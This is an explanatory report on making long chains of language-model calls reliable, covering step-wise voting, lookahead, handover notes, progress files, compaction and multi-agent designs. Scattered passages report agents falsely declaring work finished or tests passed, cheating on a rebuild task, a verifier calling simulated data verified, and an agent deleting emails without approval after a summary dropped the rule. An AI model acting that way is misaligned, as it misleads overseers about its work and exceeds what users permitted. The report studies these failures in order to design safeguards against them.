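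### Why small steps keep voting cheap

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability *p* and lowers it by one otherwise, so the lead grows by 2*p* − 1 per vote on average. If errors are rare, reaching a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average.

At *p* = 0.99, raising the margin *k* by one lets the chain be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. For a 99% chance of solving a puzzle with 100 million steps, the chain would therefore need a margin of five and about 5.1 votes per step. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. The harness can collect the votes for one step at the same time, so the waiting time grows roughly in proportion to *s* alone.

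Voting works much less well with larger calls. If a call does *m* steps and each is right with probability *p*, the whole reply is right with probability *pᵐ*. With 100 steps and *p* = 0.99, 37% of replies are completely right, and the rest go wrong in many different places. With 1,000 steps, only about one reply in 23,000 is completely right, so the harness might have to collect tens of thousands of replies before two match.

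Meyerson and colleagues calculate the cost by supposing that the only serious rival to the right reply is one that goes wrong at a single step. The rival has probability (1 − *p*)*p*ᵐ⁻¹, and a reply matches either the right one or the rival with probability *p*ᵐ⁻¹. The harness therefore has to buy 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹ replies for each useful vote. If *c* is the cost of generating one step, the total is about

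*c* × *s* × *k* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹(2*p* − 1)),

which grows exponentially with *m*. This may explain an apparent conflict with Sinha and colleagues, who found that majority voting barely helped when a single reply had to add up many numbers.

The exponential growth is slow for moderate values of *m*. At *p* = 0.99, ten steps per call cost about 9% more than one step per call, a hundred cost 2.7 times as much, and a thousand cost about 23,000 times as much. The formula also leaves out the cost of reading the puzzle's rules, which every call has to do. In practice, ten-step calls could easily be cheaper than single-step calls, as long as accuracy on each step stays at 99% throughout the call.

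It might well stay that high for a reasoning model. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 additions. Models that didn't write out their working failed beyond six numbers. Addition is an easy case, however, because a model can add groups of numbers separately and combine the sums, whereas each move in a puzzle depends on the position that the previous move left.

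### The million-move run

Before attempting the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each candidate model's error rate on a random sample of moves. The rates barely changed as the number of disks grew, which suggested that the sample would predict the full run. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models. More capable reasoning models cost more per token, and even one that made no errors would have cost more for a million calls.

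The calculation gave a margin of *k* = 3 for a 95% chance of success. This margin is enough only if the error rate is below about one in 270, which gpt-4.1-mini achieved. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of success would be only 34%. Each call received the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting positions, and the winning answer became the input for the next step.

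The harness discarded any reply that ran past 750 tokens or didn't follow the required format, and requested a new one, even though a few lines of code could have repaired the formatting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones, because the model tended to reason in circles. Such replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they came in clusters. When long replies were allowed and bad formatting was repaired, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than independent errors would predict. Discarding these replies removed some of the clusters.

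The run finished without an error. A single perfect run can't show whether the chance of success was 95% or 50%, but the votes provide better evidence. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided steps shrank exponentially, as the theory predicts. One unusually difficult step needed 18 rounds.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied or assumed most of what makes this possible:

- Every prompt contained the winning strategy, so the model never had to find one.
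- The researchers had already divided the task into steps, and each step had one right answer that the harness could compare exactly with other replies.
- The right answer had to be more likely than not at every step. If wrong replies are scattered over several answers, it is enough for the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one.
- Errors had to be mostly independent. In two trial runs over 10,000 sampled moves, gpt-4.1-mini never failed on the same move twice.

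Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly. They chose the puzzle to study reliability over very long chains of steps. Their result shows that a modest model can carry out a million dependent steps if somebody has already made each step easy, but it provides much less evidence about work in which some steps are hard.

### When a few steps are hard

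Pushkin and Abbé tested the same approach on Checkers Jumping, the puzzle in which two rows of *n* pieces swap places. They first compared three ways of executing the winning strategy for this puzzle and the Towers of Hanoi, with the strategy included in the prompt each time. In a single-shot run, the model gives every move in one reply. In a restarted run, the model makes as many moves as it can, and then a new call continues from the resulting position. In the third method, each call makes exactly one move.

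All four reasoning models solved substantially larger puzzles with one move per call than with the other methods, even though the two OpenAI models used high reasoning effort for the single-shot runs and low effort for the rest. Restarting also keeps the context short but did worse than one move per call, which suggests that context length isn't the only problem. Other moves in the same reply also seem to interfere. When Pushkin and Abbé asked a model to solve a tiny version of the puzzle before the real one in the same reply, it did worse than when it started directly on the real one.

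With one move per call, later calls can't undo a mistake. This hardly mattered in the Towers of Hanoi, because the error rate stayed below 8% at every step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few had very many. From *n* = 12 upwards, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on some steps, and GPT-5.2 had similar trouble at *n* = 15.

In most of these mistakes, the model picked a legal and sensible move but copied the new position wrongly. It would drop a piece from a long row of identical red pieces, or add one to a row of blue ones. In the Towers of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes copying easier. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces or the squares but didn't test this. A harness could also take only the move from the model and update the board with ordinary code, which would avoid this kind of error.

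More votes can't fix such a step. If *p* is below one half and the wrong votes agree, the ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* in the voting formula is greater than 1. Requiring a larger margin raises that ratio to a higher power, so it takes more calls and makes the right answer less likely to win. At *p* = 0.4, a single call is right 40% of the time, a vote with a margin of three is right 23% of the time, and a vote with a margin of four is right 16% of the time. Even if every other step is perfect, the chain can't succeed more often than this step does.

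### Looking ahead

In Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, the model first makes eight separate predictions of the next move and the resulting position. Only if these disagree, the model works out sequences of eight moves, starting from the current position and also from the previous two or three. Each sequence contains an answer for the current step, and the harness collects answers until one leads by three.

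The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with a margin of three wherever there is voting:

| Model and puzzle size | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, *n* = 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini, *n* = 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 52 |
| o4-mini, *n* = 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2, *n* = 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, *n* = 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
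| GPT-5.2, *n* = 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2, *n* = 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The first row shows how misleading an average error rate can be. Without voting, o4-mini solved 14% of the 143-move puzzles, which is what a model with a uniform accuracy of about 98.6% per step would do. Voting with a margin of three raised o4-mini's success to 76%, but would have raised it to more than 99.9% if the errors had been uniform and independent.

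Longer puzzles weren't always harder. With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one. In a chain like this, the least accurate steps matter more than the number of steps, and a designer who measures only average accuracy on a sample of steps may miss them.

Looking ahead can expose a bad move before the model commits to it, and results for GPT-5.2 at *n* = 15 suggest that it can also help the model get a hard step right. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two or three steps earlier. Once it had begun a sequence correctly, it usually continued correctly. The same tendency to continue a pattern that spreads mistakes through a history can therefore also help a model get a difficult step right, if the history is short and correct.

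LEAD can miss errors that a model makes consistently, because it looks ahead only when the eight predictions disagree. If a model makes the same mistake 90% of the time, all eight predictions will be wrong in the same way in about 43% of cases (0.9⁸), and the harness will accept the error without looking ahead. The hard steps differed from model to model, so drawing the eight predictions from two or three models might expose some of these errors.

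The method also uses many tokens. At *n* = 13, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens per puzzle with one move per call, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. That many may be justified for a step that nobody can reverse, such as signing a builder's contract, but would be excessive for most of the library's notices.

### Errors that show up late

Outside puzzles, a harness often can't vote by comparing answers. If five calls each draft the contract with the library's builder, they will produce five different contracts. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge which answers are equivalent, but that model can also make mistakes. They also tried an early version of MAKER that votes on how to divide a problem, and reported promising results on multiplying large numbers.

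The hardest steps in a long project may be decisions whose consequences take a long time to appear. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on forks, points in a long task where a choice affects the work that follows. On average, accuracy fell as the amount of later work relevant to the choice increased. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting made almost no difference, changing the accuracy of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, by −0.2 and +2.2 percentage points respectively. Both models wrote the most reasoning on the forks where they did worst. They seem to have detected the difficult choices, but the evidence needed to make them correctly appeared only in the later work.

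Voting is unlikely to help much with decisions like these. If no call has the information that the new building's floor is damp, a hundred calls can all give the same wrong date for the shelves. Rolling planning at least lets a later call revise the decision once the builder has lifted the floor.

For more ordinary mistakes, a check can replace the vote. Suppose a check catches a fraction *q* of wrong outputs and passes every right one, and the harness repeats any call that fails. The share of accepted outputs that are still wrong is

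(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

If each call has a *p* = 0.99 chance of being right and the check catches a mistake with probability *q* = 0.9, about 0.1% of accepted steps are wrong, so a chain could run for nearly 690 steps instead of 69 before its chance of success fell to one half. The calculation assumes that a repeated call is as likely to be right as the first one. On a step like the hardest ones in Checkers Jumping, the harness might need to repeat the call many times, and the check could miss the same mistake on any of those repeats.

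Sometimes an error gets through and someone acts on it. Suppose a call writes 250 metres of shelving instead of 2,500, and the library sends the order. If a developer then deletes the mistake from the notes so that later calls don't repeat it, as the research on self-conditioning might suggest, those calls won't know that the supplier has the wrong order and can't correct it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studies this situation and finds that deleting the error makes things worse. It points out that earlier experiments on self-conditioning inserted mistakes into a model's history without any outside environment for those mistakes to affect.

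The best compromise is probably to remove the faulty working and keep its consequences. The next call's prompt needs to include the fact that the supplier has an order for 250 metres and the fact that the building needs 2,500, but it can leave out the page of arithmetic that produced the 250.

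## How do calls without memory hand work to one another?

A later call may need to know about many things besides the wrong shelving order. It has to rediscover, guess or do without anything the notes and files leave out.

### What a handover note needs to contain

The planning call that revises the library's timetable in month five, after the discovery of the damp floor, might leave this note:

```
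Good progress this month. The builder found a problem with the
floor but has it under control. We revised the schedule and dealt
with the shelves. Next: keep preparing for the move.
```

A person who had followed the project all month might find this adequate. A fresh call couldn't tell from it when the books move or why, and would probably assume that the shelves need no more attention. A better note would be:

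```
GOAL      Move the library and return the old keys by the end of
          month 12. (Copied from the council's decision.)
LIMITS    Close for at most 3 weeks. Keep a study room open for
          all of month 10. Spend at most $500,000. (Copied.)
DECIDED   Move the books in the first 3 weeks of month 11. Not in
          month 10, because the closure would hit the exams.
DONE      Rebooked the movers for month 11.
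          Checked: their written confirmation is in movers.pdf.
OPEN      The supplier has an order for 250 metres of shelf, due in
          month 6. We need 2,500 metres in month 8.
UNSURE    The floor should be dry by the end of month 7. This is the
          builder's estimate from month 5. Nobody has measured since.
NEXT      Call the supplier. Correct the quantity and the date, and
          get both in writing.
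```

The note gives the reason beside the decision because circumstances change. If the movers later offer a discount for month ten, a call given only the date might accept, while a call also given the reason could refuse. The entry under DONE names a file that the next call can open, so it doesn't have to rely on the note. The line about the floor gives a source and a date, so a call in month seven can detect that the estimate is two months old and ask the builder again. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which proposes removing parts of a history instead of summarising it, objects to prose summaries because they turn a chain of reasoning into a story and erase where each conclusion came from.

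One note can't hold a year's work. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about experiments at Anthropic, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe a handover in two parts. One is a dated log of what each session tried, which faults came up and whether the fixes worked. The other is a description of the project and its files, and sessions update it as things change. A new session reads the description first and searches the log when something looks odd.

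### A task list and a progress file

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness built around such records. The company's engineers had run Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with a brief instruction, such as to build a copy of its chat website, claude.ai. The attempts failed in two main ways. Early on, a session would try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. Even with compaction switched on, the next session had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in the project, a session would see that much of the application already worked and declare the whole job finished.

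In the new harness, the first session expands the user's request into a list of features, starts a progress file, writes a script that launches the application, and saves everything in git. It doesn't build any of the features. Git is a version control program that stores each saved version of a set of files, called a commit, with a message about what changed. Later sessions can see what earlier ones did and go back to a version that worked.

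For the chat website, the list had more than 200 entries, each with a description, steps for testing it, and a field that starts out as false. An entry for the library might look like this:

```
{
  "item":   "Readers can study in the library throughout month 10",
  "steps":  ["Confirm which building stays open",
             "Confirm staff for every opening hour",
             "Confirm that desks stay until month 11"],
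  "passes": false
}
```

Every later session uses the same tools and system prompt as the first, but a different opening prompt directs it through a fixed routine:

1. Check the working folder, then read the progress file and the recent commits.
2. Read the feature list and choose the most important unfinished item.
3. Launch the application and test its basic functions, in case the last session broke something.
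4. Build the one chosen feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. Mark the feature as passing, commit the code and add a summary to the progress file.

The prompt tells these sessions to change only the "passes" field in the list. ZenML's summary of the design, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), quotes the prompt's wording that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Anthropic also chose JSON for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document. Sessions could still tamper with the list, but a harness could prevent this by letting them edit it only through a small program that rejects changes to any other field.

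The list makes it harder for a session to claim too early that the work is finished, because 140 entries are still marked false. But a session can wrongly mark an entry as passing. Claude often did this after testing the code without noticing that the feature failed for a user. Browser testing helped a lot, but the browser tool couldn't display built-in alert windows, and features that relied on them had more bugs.

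The list itself can also be wrong. Prabaker and Wilson point out that a first session that writes out hundreds of features can commit all later sessions to its design mistakes. If the library's first list omits the exams, forty sessions may complete every item without mentioning them. ZenML also notes that Anthropic published no measurements, so it is hard to know how much each part of the harness contributes.

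### Dividing work among sessions that run at the same time

The November harness runs one session at a time. When several sessions run at once, two may choose the same task or change the same file. One solution is a coordinating call, which reads the task list, gives each worker a different item and combines the results. The workers then need little information about each other, but the coordinator has to understand the whole project well enough to assign the work, and its mistakes affect every worker.

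*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 with no coordinator. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Each copy worked in its own isolated environment. Whenever a session ended, a loop started a new one with an empty context and the same prompt, which contained general instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and decide what to do next.

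The sessions shared one git repository, and claimed work by means of lock files:

1. A session writes a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, into a shared folder of current tasks and sends it to the repository.
2. Git refuses changes from a copy of the project that lacks the latest version. If two sessions claim the same task, the slower one has to fetch the other's changes first, finds the lock file and picks something else.
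3. When the work is finished, the session fetches everyone else's changes, combines them with its own, sends the result to the repository and deletes the lock.

Two sessions often changed the same lines, and Claude usually reconciled the versions. A session may crash and leave its lock file behind, so a harness should probably give each lock an expiry time.

Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. On average, each session read roughly a million tokens, wrote roughly 70,000 and cost roughly $10. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

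The tests largely took the place of a coordinator. While hundreds of tests were failing, each session could pick a different one to fix, and the result showed whether it had succeeded. This stopped working when the sessions began to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. They could not share out the work again until Carlini found a new way to divide it. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the bug was probably in the files compiled with Claude's compiler, so different sessions could look for different bugs.

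Carlini also put a lot of effort into helping new sessions get started. He told them to update progress files frequently, and a session stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. His test programs printed only a few lines and put details in a log, with the word ERROR and the cause on the same line so that a simple search would find both. Even so, the sessions often wrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

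Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but still concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. The compiler can't produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it uses GCC for that stage. The programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with every optimisation turned off. Some projects don't build with it, so it can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.

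The experiment shows that hundreds of short sessions can add to one large product with no shared memory except files. But it had large sets of ready-made tests and a finished compiler to compare against. The library has nothing similar, so a person would have to supply many of the checks.

### Compaction and reset

In a later article on harness design, Anthropic compares compaction, which continues a session from a summary, with a reset, which starts a new session. Compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the model a fresh start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which the engineers call "context anxiety". Resets fixed this where compaction had not, but they added cost, delay and complexity. Anthropic dropped them once a newer model had largely stopped wrapping up early.

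A reset discards anything not saved in the files, such as a half-formed suspicion about the builder, but leaves the files unchanged. Compaction shortens and rewords everything, so a limit such as "at most 3 weeks" can become "a short closure".

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises both common rules for when to compact the context. If the harness compacts only when the context is nearly full, outdated and mistaken material has already influenced the model for many steps. If it compacts at fixed intervals, it may interrupt a subtask and erase information the model still needs. A bounded call avoids the second problem if it ends when its task does.

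Summaries of long histories are also unreliable. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that their length and content become less stable as the history grows. The summaries also compress the newest findings as heavily as the oldest, so the agent has to work out the newest ones again. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's Codex displays a warning after compaction that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

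No summariser can avoid this problem entirely. *KVMem* (2026), which describes a system for keeping very long histories available, gives a short argument. Let *C* be a method that shortens a history. Because it discards information, there can be two different histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ for which

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂).

In the first history, the shelf supplier promises in writing to deliver in month eight. In the second, the supplier says on the phone that month eight should be fine. Both could be recorded as "Supplier confirmed month 8." If the shelves arrive late and a call has to decide whether the library can demand compensation, the right answer differs between the two histories. The call receives the same text in both, so even a perfect model can't be right in both cases from that text alone. The same argument applies to the note a session leaves before a reset.

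### Keeping the full record

The loss is permanent only if nobody keeps the original, which Anthropic's Managed Agents service preserves in an event log. The log is append-only, meaning that software adds entries at the end and doesn't rewrite old ones. In the first version of the service, the log, the harness and the place where the model ran its code all shared one container, an isolated environment on a server, so the session was lost if the container failed. The engineers then separated the three. The harness now sends each event to the log as it happens. If the container fails, the harness reports this to the model as a failed tool call, and the model can ask for a new container.

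The `getEvents` function selects entries by position, so a new call can continue reading where the last one stopped or go back to the entries just before a particular moment. In the library's case, a call that detects the order for 250 metres could fetch the events before it and find the faulty calculation. Compaction can still keep the prompt short, but it no longer destroys the only copy of the events.

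The separation also let sessions start without waiting for a container they might not need, which cut the median wait for the first token by roughly 60%. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the log helps an agent finish its task.

An experiment in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a full record may not help much by itself. Before each compaction, the harness saved the whole history to a file, and the summary gave the file's location. When reproducing research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with this setup as with a summary alone, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The test covered only three papers, with two runs each. An agent needs some sign that the summary left something out before it will search the file, and a smooth summary contains few such signs.

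### Repeated work, false completion and stale facts

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent could finish a task after a single compaction of its history. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three trial runs, and interrupted one successful run of each at 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. One of twelve models then shortened the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from this summary with only as many actions as the successful run had needed. On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it finished 68.5%.

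The results differed sharply between searching the web and fixing software. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent finished:

| Point of interruption | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files but no summary | Coding, starting over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

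In the search tasks, the evidence was mainly in the history, so a later interruption put more of it at risk. In the coding tasks, much of the progress was already in the files. Early on, the files alone worked as well as the files with a summary. Later, the summary added about 14 percentage points, probably because files don't show which approaches had failed or what the agent intended to do next. For the library, this suggests that calls should save documents such as the signed contract and the supplier's emails, and use notes mainly for information those documents don't contain.

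The test was harsh, so failure rates in ordinary use should be lower. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens when they were interrupted, so the summaries had a few hundred tokens, and the agent had no spare actions to recover with. Among the failed runs, those whose summary had left out something critical were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries had presented an unsettled idea as settled in 57% of the runs that ended too early, compared with 46% of those that ran out of actions. These are correlations, and the second difference is fairly small.

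Agents also repeat mistakes that someone has already corrected. Slides from UT Austin describe a session on Monday that writes a line of code that doesn't work on Windows. The user explains the fault, and the repair takes 40 minutes. On Wednesday, a fresh session in the same project writes the same line. The slides distinguish between memory stored on one person's laptop, which a colleague's agent never reads, and a guidance file inside the project. The correction belongs in the guidance file, because every agent can read it.

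A stale fact can also produce a false claim of completion. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a developer's account of working with a coding agent, describes the agent claiming that tests had passed when the only recent test run was on a different version of the code. Another time, the agent submitted a change that had passed its tests against an old version of the main code but failed when merged into the current one. Meiklejohn added programs that block uploads unless the tests ran after the latest commit and the code includes the latest changes to the main code. He wrote 52 such safeguards in two weeks, each after an incident.

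A harness can apply the same rule to any note by storing what each claim depends on and when somebody last checked it. When the floor's completion date changes, the harness marks the movers' booking as unchecked. Otherwise, the old date may look better established each time a call repeats it. Aims that nobody assigned can spread through notes in the same way.

### How summaries lose the original goal

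The main objective usually survives compaction, because an agent needs it to continue. The limits on how to pursue it are much easier to lose. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of them (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the instruction survived.

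In a wider test with several summarisers, only 17% of such instructions survived on average. That figure probably exaggerates the problem for current products, because most of the summarisers were small open models and each instruction appeared only once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, often joined from unrelated conversations. With histories of 10,000 tokens, about 90% survived in one setting.

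Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions survived the next compaction. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what to build from its own files, but a rule about what not to touch may exist only in the conversation.

The losses also accumulate. In another of their experiments, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. About 36% of the rules survived ten compactions, whereas fewer than 3% would have survived if every summary had independently dropped 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). One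 reason is that the models differed greatly. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. However, the missing rules didn't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

In the library example, after ten rounds of summaries, the notes might still include "move the library by month 12" but omit the study room. A later call could then schedule the closure for month ten and still meet every limit it had been given.

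Rules are less likely to be lost if they are kept separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues used an extra step to extract the rules from the conversation and attach them to each summary, and more than 90% survived. Fewer than 40% survived in long chats when they only asked the summariser to pay special attention to the rules. In a chain of bounded calls, the harness can copy the council's exact words from the original document into every prompt, so an omission in one note can't spread to the next.

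An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its prompt. In the email experiment, when the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of the 100 sessions. If an action is hard to undo, the harness should withhold the means to do it, such as the delete tool or the authority to sign a contract, until a person approves.

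## When does a chain of calls do better than one continuing agent?

At every handover in a chain, one call has to write notes and the next has to read them. A continuing agent avoids this work by rereading its own history, but rereading also costs money, and a long history can mislead the model. Which arrangement does better depends on the task, the model and the price of reading.

### The cost of rereading

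Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each turn, counting both what it writes and what its tools return, and the harness resends the whole history every time. The prompt is 2,000 tokens long at the first turn, 4,000 at the second and 400,000 at turn 200. In total, the model reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × (200 × 201) / 2 ≈ 40 million tokens.

An agent whose history grows by 2,000 tokens per turn reads about 40 million tokens over 200 turns. A chain of 200 calls with 8,000-token prompts reads 1.6 million, about one twenty-fifth as many. In general, an agent whose history grows by *a* tokens per turn reads *aT*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens over *T* turns, while a chain of *T* calls with fixed prompts of *b* tokens reads *bT*. The totals are equal at *T* = 2*b*/*a* − 1, which is seven turns in this example. On shorter tasks, the continuing agent reads fewer tokens.

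Compaction reduces the agent's total token use. If the harness replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 100,000 tokens, the 200 turns take about 11 million tokens.

Prompt caching narrows the difference in price further, because the provider can charge less for the part of each prompt that repeats the previous one. Suppose a repeated token costs a tenth as much as a new one. Without compaction, the agent reads 400,000 new tokens and 39.8 million repeated ones, which together cost as much as about 4.4 million new tokens. The chain's prompts share less text, so its 1.6 million tokens cost close to full price. The agent then costs less than three times as much as the chain, instead of 25 times as much. But if the library's next turn comes a month later and the provider has discarded the cached results, it charges full price for the agent's whole history again.

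Some work also needs prompts longer than 8,000 tokens. At the same cache price, the chain is cheaper only if its calls read fewer than about 22,000 tokens each on average. A call could exceed that by opening a long building contract to find a clause that the continuing agent already has in its history.

The chain can be much faster when its calls don't have to wait for one another. The library's tree, with a model merging the answers, takes 106 calls. If each call takes a minute, running them one after another takes 106 minutes. If the harness runs all the calls on a level at the same time, the whole tree takes seven minutes, because there are four rounds down the tree and three back up. Rolling planning can't be sped up this way, because each new plan needs the result of the previous step.

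### The same model, alone and in a team

Most controlled comparisons test a setup that falls between a persistent agent and a chain of bounded calls. They compare giving one model the whole task with dividing it among several agents that run on the same model, each with its own history. This measures what happens when no single context contains everything, but it doesn't isolate the effect of resets.

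Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task set and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the prompts, the tools and the maximum total number of iterations the same, and compared a single agent with four divided designs:

- *independent*: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them;
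- *centralised*: a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results;
- *decentralised*: the agents exchange messages over several rounds;
- *hybrid*: a coordinator assigns the work, and the agents can also exchange some messages.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate with the best and worst divided designs. For example, a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% is a change of +81%.

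| Task set | Single agent | Best divided design | Worst divided design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
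| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Financial analysis divides naturally into separate jobs. One agent read news and regulations, another read company filings, a third assessed the effects on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent went through the sources one after another and didn't cover enough of them. In Minecraft, by contrast, making a stone wall takes only three short steps, which are to look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. The centralised design gave one agent the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting job was necessary. The agents used up their budget on messages that were more complicated than the task.

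The divided designs also used 1.6 (independent) to 6.2 (hybrid) times as many tokens as the single agent. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a coordinator. These figures are estimates from token use in the run records. The divided designs failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from a regression on their results: adding agents helps if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and hurts if it succeeds more often. Their results include exceptions. On workplace tasks, a decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent that was already well above the threshold. On terminal tasks, the single agent was well below the threshold, but adding a coordinator made performance worse.

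Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Their divided system had one agent to talk to the customer, one to read and change records, and one to advise on company policy. They limited the number of tokens each system could write, based on what the single agent had used. They didn't limit tokens read. The single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on the total would mostly have penalised the divided system for duplicated prompts.

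The divided system scored 28 percentage points lower than the single agent on a weighted average. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. Without the limit, it matched the single agent at best and used 5.5 times as many tokens. However, the agent that planned changes to the records never saw the descriptions of the tools for making them, and the agent with the tools carried out only about a quarter of its instructions exactly as written. The results therefore reflect a bad handover as well as the division itself. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it.

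These losses are compatible with the success of the million-move puzzle run, where each call made a single move. The disk positions, the previous move and the fixed strategy were all the information required for the next call. A customer's half-stated request is much harder to pass on in a few lines. Dividing a task seems to help if its pieces are independent, like the financial sources, or if a short note can describe its current state completely. It seems to hurt if each step depends on many details of earlier ones.

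### What is the full history worth?

In theory, an agent that makes perfect use of its context does at least as well as any set of separate calls that split the same work, because the calls have no information that the agent lacks. Yang and Shi cite experiments by Tran and Kiela that roughly fit this. With equal reasoning budgets, a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

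Real agents often fail to act on evidence they have, though. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs and traced each failure to the earliest mistake that led to it. In the 88 runs from the paper's main collection, the median mistake occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's prompt and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

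All of these runs used several agents, so they can't show whether one agent would have done better. The labels are also uncertain, since a language model assigned them. In the 88 runs with a human label for the decisive step, the model's choice was within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

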